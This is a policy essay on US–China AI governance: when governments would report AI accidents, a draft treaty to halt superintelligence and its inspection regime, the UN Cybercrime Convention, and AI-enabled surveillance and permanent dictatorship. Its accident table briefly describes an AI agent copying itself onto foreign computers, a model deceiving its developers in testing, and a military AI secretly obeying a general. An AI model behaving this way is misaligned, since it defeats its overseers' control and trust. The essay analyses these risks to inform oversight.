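A government that cares only about its own position can decide whether to report an accident by comparing the damage to that position from admitting it with the expected damage from hiding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting the accident does 10 units of damage. Hiding it does none if it stays secret and 15 if the rival exposes it, because the government is then also guilty of a cover-up. The government does better to admit the accident when the chance of exposure is above 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%. If the rival can help limit the harm, and that help spares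 the government 4 units of damage, the threshold falls to 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

A confidential channel can lower the threshold further. Rulers who fear their own citizens more than foreigners may lose little by telling a rival something they would never tell the public. If they lose 4 instead of 10 by warning privately, and the warning brings no help, they should give it when the chance of exposure is above about 27%. This makes the channel more useful between governments, but only if each trusts the other to keep the secret. Officials in Washington might also learn of a dangerous accident in Hangzhou before the people of Hangzhou did, and officials in Beijing might learn of one in California before Californians did.

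The table applies this reasoning to AI accidents. Its answers are guesses, based on the nuclear accidents and outbreaks above.

| Accident | Would the rival find out anyway? | Could the rival help? | Would a government report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent copies itself onto computers in the rival's country | Probably | Yes, by shutting those computers down | Probably, perhaps after trying to stop it alone |
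| A military AI system attacks the rival by mistake | Yes, though not that it was a mistake | Yes, by not retaliating | Yes, and quickly |
| Terrorists steal a model that can help make biological weapons | Perhaps not | Yes, by looking for them | Probably, but late |
| Developers catch a model deceiving them during a test | Probably not | A little, with research | Probably not |
| Officials find that an AI system in the army secretly obeys a general | Probably not | It might prefer to help the general | No |

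The government's type matters most in the third and fourth cases, where the rival might never find out. A government that puts humanity first would report both, since other developers may be about to make the same mistake. One that puts the nation first might report the stolen model, because terrorists could use it against the nation, but would hesitate to reveal a weakness in its best AI. One that puts its own rule first would decide based on who would get the blame.

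The fourth case, an accident in which an AI deceives its developers but fails to escape, may matter most for preventing extinction. Such an accident is the best warning anyone could get, and it is easy to hide. Once an AI has spread across foreign computers, the government of the country that developed it has strong reasons to ask for help, but by then help may come too late.

Governments could make reporting near misses less risky by keeping these reports separate from the emergency channel. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Developers might describe how a model had deceived them without naming the model, the company or the date. A frightened official would be more likely to send such a report than a full one, though the rival would learn less from it.

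## Proposals to halt superintelligence under inspection

If superintelligence could kill everyone, halting its development would do more for human survival than keeping people in charge of weapons or reporting accidents. A halt would also intrude much more on the governments that agreed to it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted one.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist and that many of its numbers are guesses.

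### What the draft would require

The draft would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that many. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to show their code and data to an international technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

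Large runs need thousands of specialized chips, so the draft also covers those chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. They would use cameras, power sensors and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips in declared facilities were doing. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

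Limits on computing would not last without limits on research. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few for the draft's monitoring to cover. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in both countries and place auditors in some organizations.

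A council, initially with only the United States and China as members, would run the agreement by consensus. It could order up to 20 inspections a year of suspected secret sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But since both members have to agree, each could veto an inspection of its own sites.

As a last resort, either country could still act alone if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project. It could hack, seize or bomb the hardware, but not as a pretext for "regime change". This would turn the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect into a legal right. The target would have promised not to retaliate, but a nuclear power might well break that promise.

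### The price for those in power

In the earlier survival arithmetic, this pact lowers the risk of extinction and raises the rulers' risk of losing office. Scher and colleagues list its main costs as lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, losses for industry and investors, and some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Rulers would also face costs that their countries would not. The table lists likely ones, which are inferred because neither government has negotiated over the draft.

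| Provision | Cost to Communist Party leaders | Cost to an American president and governing party |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | Americans may learn how the Party watches and censors citizens | Opponents can campaign against Chinese inspectors on American soil |
| Protected whistleblowers | Engineers and officials can inform foreigners and claim asylum | Staff can expose classified projects or favours to companies |
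| Independent regulators | An authority outside Party control | Less power to reward and punish companies |
| No larger models | Slower growth, and a chip industry stuck behind its rivals | A fall in share prices, perhaps just before an election |
| No better AI for policing or campaigns | Small at first, because existing systems keep running | Small at first, for the same reason |

The whistleblower rules would probably trouble the Party most. They protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, and require governments to offer informants and their families asylum. But the draft requires the technical body both to protect informants' identities and to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer used the official channel to report a violation by the Chinese government, that government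 might therefore receive the report, which would reassure the Party and endanger the engineer. Fixing this flaw would make cheating easier to discover and the agreement harder for the Party to sign. American presidents would have complaints too, since administrations of both parties have prosecuted officials for leaking secrets.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on national regulators who are free from political interference and can stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. In China such a regulator would contradict the Party's leadership of the state. Chinese regulators can be very forceful, as they were in 2020 when they stopped the huge share sale of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation. But they were following the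 leadership's wishes, and a treaty would need regulators who could also act against those wishes.

A Chinese AI laboratory might not obey an order to halt, even if Beijing were sincere in giving it. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A city proud of its AI company would have similar reasons to help it hide a training run. The company could also train several models below the limit and combine them. National leaders might comply only until China could make enough advanced chips of its own.

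China's civil nuclear industry is an encouraging counterexample. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites there alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Those agencies needed competent staff, and foreigners needed enough access to check their work, but the agencies did not have to be independent. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, which asks each country only for a domestic agency and relies on foreign inspectors for the rest.

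The nuclear precedent is limited, though. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civil sites to offer for inspection and excludes its weapons sites. Power reactors also contain few of the Party's political secrets. The precedent shows that the Party will admit inspectors where they can't learn much that threatens its rule.

American presidents don't always welcome independent regulators either. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for specified causes such as neglect of duty. A president who wants to control that commission would be unlikely to want an AI regulator with the power to close the country's most valuable companies.

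The draft limits how much rulers would lose by giving up AI, because it lets people go on using existing models and exempts research on particular applications such as medicine. Police forces and political parties, for example, could keep their cameras and chatbots. Rulers would lose more later, through slower growth. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general problem with technologies that have both civilian and military uses, since governments that want to limit the weapons don't want to give up the valuable civilian products.

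### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races cost both sides money, and each could check on the other by sending inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom do this because inspections strong enough to catch cheating often also reveal secrets that the inspecting side could use in a war or a coup.

They derive this from a model in which one country may secretly arm and the other watches. An agreement has to meet two conditions. First, the chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a discount for delay, the condition is:

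[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *t* is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheat loses if caught. *G* is what a cheat gains by succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10%, *S* is 2 and *k* is 0.1. Inspectors then need a 39% chance of noticing cheating if *G* is 10, and a 94% chance if *G* is 20. Intrusive inspections are most necessary for the leaders who least believe in the danger, because a leader who expected to control superintelligence would gain enormously by cheating. A leader who expected it to kill everyone would gain nothing by cheating and would need hardly any watching.

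The second condition is that inspectors do not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If even the least intrusive inspection that meets the first condition violates the second, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors, almost always at sites connected with his personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection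 request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is hard to know, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam regardless of what weapons he had. But his fear was reasonable, and the case shows that a ruler may refuse inspectors even when he has no forbidden weapons.

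### Secrets from rivals and secrets from citizens

Coe and Vaynman write that governments hide things from "foreign or domestic enemies". Their model combines the two into a single cost, but for AI it helps to separate them.

Britain between the world wars mainly feared exposure to other countries. Its government opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This worry was about national survival, and any British government would have shared it.

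Saddam feared exposure that could end his rule, and foreigners might pass what they learned to his opponents at home. The Soviet Union had a milder version of this problem in the 1980s. According to Coe and Vaynman, its political leaders decided that the armed forces were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. That made it easier for Gorbachev to accept inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, because he could tolerate embarrassing his generals.

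Reciprocity helps with secrets kept from a rival, because each side learns some secrets in return for revealing others, but it does little for secrets kept from citizens. Chinese officials who learned how American laboratories work would be no safer from a Chinese public that had learned how the police use AI. Confidential inspections help more, but only if the rival keeps the secret, since under the draft both governments would see all the results. An American administration might likewise fear that Chinese inspectors would discover and publish how its intelligence agencies use AI on Americans.

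The Iraqi misunderstanding could easily happen again. Suppose Chinese officials turned inspectors away from a police data centre because it held files on dissidents. American officials might conclude that the centre was hosting a forbidden training run. Under the draft, they could then treat the refusal as evidence for attacking China, which, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons.

### Checks that reveal less

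One reply is that better technology can let inspectors learn whether a country is cheating and almost nothing else. The 1987 missile treaty is a precedent. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The two sides settled for less intrusive inspections. At one type of site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

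Some checks on AI would also protect both the nation's secrets and the regime's. With the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a large model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables, which would prevent large training runs without revealing what the chips were computing. Sensors for power and heat would similarly reveal little. The draft also calls for governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers. Scher and colleagues want this because it makes checking easier, but it would also keep inspectors away from unrelated files.

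Remote checks would be better still, because no foreigner would need to enter the building. Scher and colleagues think such checks are not yet reliable, since owners could probably evade them by exploiting flaws in current chips. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that could withstand a hostile government, and think adding these to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, their draft relies on on-site inspectors or on switching the chips off. They also mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would reveal few secrets but would give a rival control over part of the national economy.

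Discreet checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, governments would need spies, informants, electricity records and searches, which are just what a secretive regime fears. No sensor can detect a researcher working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so the draft depends on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover such work.

Existing models may now be able to do forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models were not obviously good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could largely ignore what people used them for. Zhipu's use of AI agents in its own development suggests that this judgment is out of date. If so, inspectors would need to know what the permitted models were being used for, including by the police and the army. Inspections will have to reveal more the longer governments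 wait, which will make them harder for rulers to accept.

Technology therefore resolves the objection for declared data centres running harmless models, but it helps much less with secret sites, researchers and models that can do research.

### Who supports a halt in late 2026

The strongest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Trump rejects its premise. A national ban would have a limited effect. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped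 without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The heads of the leading companies want milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. The plan would harm a president much less than the treaty would, because the evaluators would not be agents of a foreign rival. The power to block training might even appeal to an administration that wanted influence over the companies.

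At the end of November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that developers could easily game this measure. That would be a serious defect in a treaty, because inspectors would have to look much more closely to catch the cheating.

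Governments have signed a weaker text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. Its signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, with attention to loss of control as well as misuse, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

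The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but no longer included Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, although Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The Trump administration seems to prefer voluntary promises at home, such as the accord described in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

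The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text omits it. The difference may be only a late edit, since none of the versions gives foreign inspectors a right of entry.

The governments that signed also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Bahrain, a monarchy that imprisons critics, made this promise along with the democracies. It has no leading AI developer, so few of its residents would have anything to report. The promise would matter far more coming from China or the United States, because most of the people with something to report work there.

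Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical path to their treaty. It starts with joint declarations and research on verification, continues with secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then adds inspections and limits. The Lima understanding and the planned channel for AI incidents resemble the early steps, which require little of rulers.

Domestic political change might make the later steps possible. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can help enemies reach arms control agreements. Gorbachev accepted inspectors in his third year in office, after his predecessors had refused them for decades. An American election could bring a similar change by January 2029. Xi has no fixed term, and nobody outside the Party's leadership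 knows when he will leave office.

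## Surveillance, censorship and propaganda: what security pacts leave out

Even the strictest draft treaty on superintelligence would let police forces keep the AI they already use to watch people. Rival governments seldom bargain over how they control their own citizens. When they do sign an agreement on "security" in technology, they may mean different things by the word, as happened with the internet.

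### Two meanings of security online

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, asked the United Nations to take up "international information security". He warned that terrorists or criminals might exploit information technology, with disastrous consequences. In its draft resolution, Russia asked governments whether they wanted new legal regimes to protect global networks and "combat information criminality", according to a United Nations press release (1998). The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and annual resolutions followed, according to the fact sheet *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*.

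Governments could support the resolution without agreeing on what it meant, because it only asked them to suggest definitions. Western officials mostly spoke of cyber security, the protection of computers, networks and data from attack. Russian and Chinese officials used "information security" to mean both that and protection from hostile ideas. In Just Security, Alexander Seger, a former Council of Europe official, points to a doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in September 2000, which aimed in part to prevent "illegal informational and psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society".

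In June 2009 China, Russia and four Central Asian states put both meanings into a treaty, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*. The list of threats in Annex 2 begins with "information weapons" that could disrupt transport and communications, which any government would fear. But Seger also quotes a passage on information that "distorts the perception of the political system, social order, domestic and foreign policy". An official could easily call an accurate article about a minister's secret bank account a distortion. Such an article may harm only the minister and the ruling party, whereas an attack on the power grid harms the whole country.

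Elected governments fear foreign messages too. The European Union banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 Congress voted to force the sale of TikTok, partly because supporters of the bill thought the Chinese government might influence what Americans saw. RT and TikTok challenged these measures in court and lost. Western governments are therefore less consistent in opposing censorship than their diplomats sometimes suggest, although neither measure made it a crime for citizens to criticize their own government.

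### The UN Cybercrime Convention

Western governments already had a treaty on computer crime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Russia helped prepare it but refused to sign because it objected to a clause on access to data across borders. Russia later set out to replace the convention, and in December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted to start work on a new treaty, over the opposition of the United States, Japan and most of Europe.

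The independent Russian news site Meduza compares the final treaty with Russia's 2021 draft in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Negotiators removed incitement to subversion, extremist and terrorist crimes, the rehabilitation of Nazism and the use of digital information to mislead people. China had also wanted to criminalize the "dissemination of false information", according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. The final treaty has eleven offences, mostly hacking, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. At the last session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the treaty omitted the most dangerous crimes.

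Russia did better on police powers. Under the official text, which the Council of the EU has published, each government must give its authorities the power to:

- order anyone to preserve data for up to 90 days, with renewals if national law allows them
- make people hand over data they control, and make service providers identify their customers
- search computers, and require people who understand a system to help
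- record in real time who is communicating with whom
- intercept the content of messages in serious cases, which national law defines

Governments can also make companies keep the monitoring secret. Most of these powers cover electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes that don't involve hacking.

Governments must also help one another collect evidence of any "serious crime". The opening articles, which Kaya reproduces in *United Nations Convention Against Cybercrime*, define a serious crime as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If a government made "discrediting the army" punishable by five years, it could ask another country for the emails of a journalist who had fled there.

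The other country could refuse to help if the act was not a crime under its own law, or if it had substantial grounds for believing that the purpose was to punish someone for their political opinions. But the treaty only permits refusal in these cases and does not require it. Under another article, nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of free expression, and Article 24 requires respect for human rights, proportionality and, "as appropriate", judicial or other independent review. Most of these safeguards come from national law, so they are weakest where judges obey the government.

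Iran tried to delete several of these protections in August 2024. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists how each country voted.

| Iran proposed to delete | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement that the treaty doesn't permit suppressing human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 | For | Abstained | For | Against |
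| The safeguards on police powers (Article 24) | 11 | 110 | 30 | For | No vote recorded | Against | Against |
| The clause on refusing politically motivated requests | 25 | 109 | 17 | For | For | For | Against |

These votes are better evidence of what governments want than their signatures are, because each vote concerned a specific limit on state power. But governments of the same type didn't always vote the same way. India, which has competitive elections, voted with Russia twice, while many autocracies abstained or voted to keep the protections. The committee then approved the whole treaty without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it that December.

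Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. They included Iran, North Korea and several of their adversaries, according to GI-TOC, a research group on organized crime. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, among them Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States has not signed. After the Hanoi ceremony, the State Department told The Record only that it was still reviewing the treaty.

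The UN cybercrime treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that all three opted out of the clause that lets one government take another to the International Court of Justice over the treaty. None of these governments is known for tolerating critics, and their opt-outs will make it harder for other countries to hold them to the treaty's safeguards.

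Defenders stress that the safeguards are legally binding. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, backed the treaty in its *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025) on the expectation that every party would carry out these obligations in good faith. Seger adds that most of the text copies the Budapest Convention, so Russia failed to get the treaty it wanted. He used to help run the Budapest system and has some reason to see the outcome as a win for it, but the list of deleted offences supports his claim.

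Walker and Oliveira (2024) report in *The final call* that most outside groups following the talks feared autocratic regimes would use the treaty to obtain data for repression. Seger shares some of this fear.

Both sides may be right about different countries. German judges will probably refuse a Russian request for a dissident's emails, and Belarusian police would probably have granted one without any treaty. The treaty could matter most where many exiles live and the government wants good relations with the state they fled. Thailand, which signed the treaty in Hanoi, sent 40 Uyghurs back to China in February 2025. A formal request under a UN treaty would help officials in such a country cooperate, and they would find a refusal harder to explain.

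Outsiders may also have trouble exposing abuse. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on the role of non-governmental groups in overseeing the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, note that some of the disputed proposals would restrict mention of the situation in particular countries.

### The argument returns with AI

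As part of the compromise, governments agreed to negotiate a protocol that could add more crimes, with the first session due in Vienna in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla report that, in the opening proposals, China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, while Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and provides for more electronic surveillance and undercover work online.

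Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the EU want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone fills it. The United States thinks the talks are premature because the main treaty is still untested, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support a protocol, but a narrower one than Russia wants.

Some lies told with AI do serious harm. A faked emergency warning, for example, could send crowds into the path of a flood. A treaty could be written to cover only lies like that. Under China's proposal, however, each government would decide what is false, so police who had called a story about a local official a rumour could ask for foreign help in finding its source.

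In February 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that after its progress on cybercrime, Russia was interested in similar agreements on AI, according to TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners*.

### What two AI texts forbid

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for human control of AI and protection of privacy, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A declaration China issued at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 also called for joint action against AI-made disinformation. China's action plan of July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty among its principles.

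Many governments have good reasons to welcome a rule against influence operations in other countries. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines. Such a rule would have protected Filipinos' health as well as their government. But it would also be convenient for Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of China and so would not accept that operations there were interference in another country. Microsoft found that a group linked to the Chinese state used AI-generated material to try to influence Taiwan's election in January 2024.

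The Initiative places no comparable limit on what a government does at home. It opposes the illegal collection of personal information, but the government decides what is legal. China's rules for chatbots require companies to protect the political system from their users. "Social order" in the Initiative therefore covers any order a government has imposed by any means.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, focuses on protecting citizens. Governments that join must try to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. When an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they should get enough information to challenge its use, and an effective remedy.

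National defence is outside the convention, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their "national security interests". Governments using this exemption are still supposed to respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but they don't have to follow the convention's procedures, such as those on remedies. Spies have legitimate secrets, and no large state would have joined without some exemption. But this one is broad, because the agencies best able to watch journalists and opposition politicians often work on national security. European states also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. The United States, which signed the AI convention under Biden, is not subject to a court of this kind.

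| Use of AI | China's Initiative | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda aimed at another country | Opposes it | No specific ban, and intelligence work may be exempt |
| Propaganda aimed at a government's own voters | Opposes manipulating opinion, but sets no duty or check | Requires protection of public debate and free opinion |
| Police surveillance of citizens | Opposes only illegal collection of data | Requires safeguards, unless the government invokes national security |
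| Censorship of a government's critics | No limit | Requires respect for free expression, with the same exemption |
| Force | A political statement | A binding treaty for governments that ratify it |

### Repression that stays within borders

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used a data system that gathers information on residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch took apart a copy of the police app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or stopped using a smartphone. The system didn't need very advanced AI, because the police had enough officers to check the people flagged by its crude criteria.

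Better AI lets police monitor people with fewer officers, and some evidence suggests that this surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it after unrest. Good weather normally brings people out to protest, but it then had less effect in places that had bought more. The method can't show what individual protesters were thinking, and police may have introduced other measures along with the cameras. The result is still consistent with the police's presumed aim of preventing protests.

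Elected governments are buying similar tools. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. Within months, its police were using street cameras with facial recognition to identify and fine people who protested against the government. Georgia had not ratified the convention, so it had no duty to carry it out. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The department described this as a security measure, but critics said it punished speech.

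None of these cases directly endangers a rival power, which helps explain why American and Chinese officials don't negotiate about them. A pact that limited surveillance would raise *o*, the rulers' risk of losing power, and would do little for the other side. A ban on AI propaganda across borders might benefit both governments by protecting each from the other. But they would have to define propaganda, and Chinese officials would probably include foreign reporting on Xinjiang, which an American government could not lawfully suppress.

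### A dictatorship that never ends

The worst outcome discussed so far is a regime causing human extinction by accident or in a gamble. Some writers think a regime that simply stayed in power forever would be about as catastrophic.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian governments had not lasted. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China grew milder after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over, who could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan argued that technology might remove these weaknesses, because better surveillance would find dissenters, longer lives would delay succession, and personality tests could keep doubters out of the leadership. A world government would also remove the threat of foreign armies and the example of freer, richer countries.

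Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His guess was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if only one country remained. He presented these figures as intuitions. He also suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, since people would be alive to suffer it.

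The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar classification in *The Precipice* (2020) without claiming that tyranny is worse than death. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a terrible world order that people could never escape. By this definition, a dictatorship that killed millions would not count if it fell after a century, but a less bloody one that lasted forever would. Ord therefore considers the mere survival of the species too low a standard.

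AI makes it more plausible that a regime could last forever. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that a regime could store an exact record of its goals and entrust them to AI systems that never age, tire or abandon them. Copies of these systems could check one another for errors. If such systems also replaced soldiers and police, as in an AI-enabled coup, people could no longer bring the regime down by refusing orders. This assumes that people can make very capable AI obey, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

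A common reply is that survival must come first because extinction is permanent and a tyranny may not be. Bertrand Russell made this case in 1958 in an exchange with the philosopher Sidney Hook, who was willing to risk nuclear war to resist communism. Russell thought a communist victory would be a disaster but preferred it to the end of the human race. He argued that bad regimes soften, citing Genghis Khan, whose grandson Kublai was a civilized ruler. The Soviet Union's later history largely supported his view.

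The reply depends on how likely a tyranny is to fall in any given year. If the chance is 1%, about 37% of such regimes would last a century, but almost none would last a thousand years. If AI cut the chance to 0.01%, about 90% would last a thousand years. Russell's examples all come from a world in which rulers died and needed other people to obey them, so they are poor evidence about a regime with neither weakness. But the claim that AI would make a regime permanent is also a forecast, and people have often been wrong about which governments would last. Extinction requires no such forecast, because it is certainly permanent.

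That is a good reason to give extinction more weight, though not unlimited weight. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a pact cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, but makes a worldwide dictatorship more likely by putting all powerful AI under government control. If the dictatorship could never end and was as bad as extinction, the pact would be worth signing only if it raised the risk of dictatorship by less than 8 percentage points. If the dictatorship had an even chance of ending someday, the limit would be 16 points, leaving aside what people suffered in the meantime.

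A pact between governments that remain independent should add much less than that, if Caplan is right that the number of countries matters so much. It would add more if the governments also promised to protect each other from "harmful" information. People under a dictatorship, including officials who might one day reform it, would then lose sight of freer countries.
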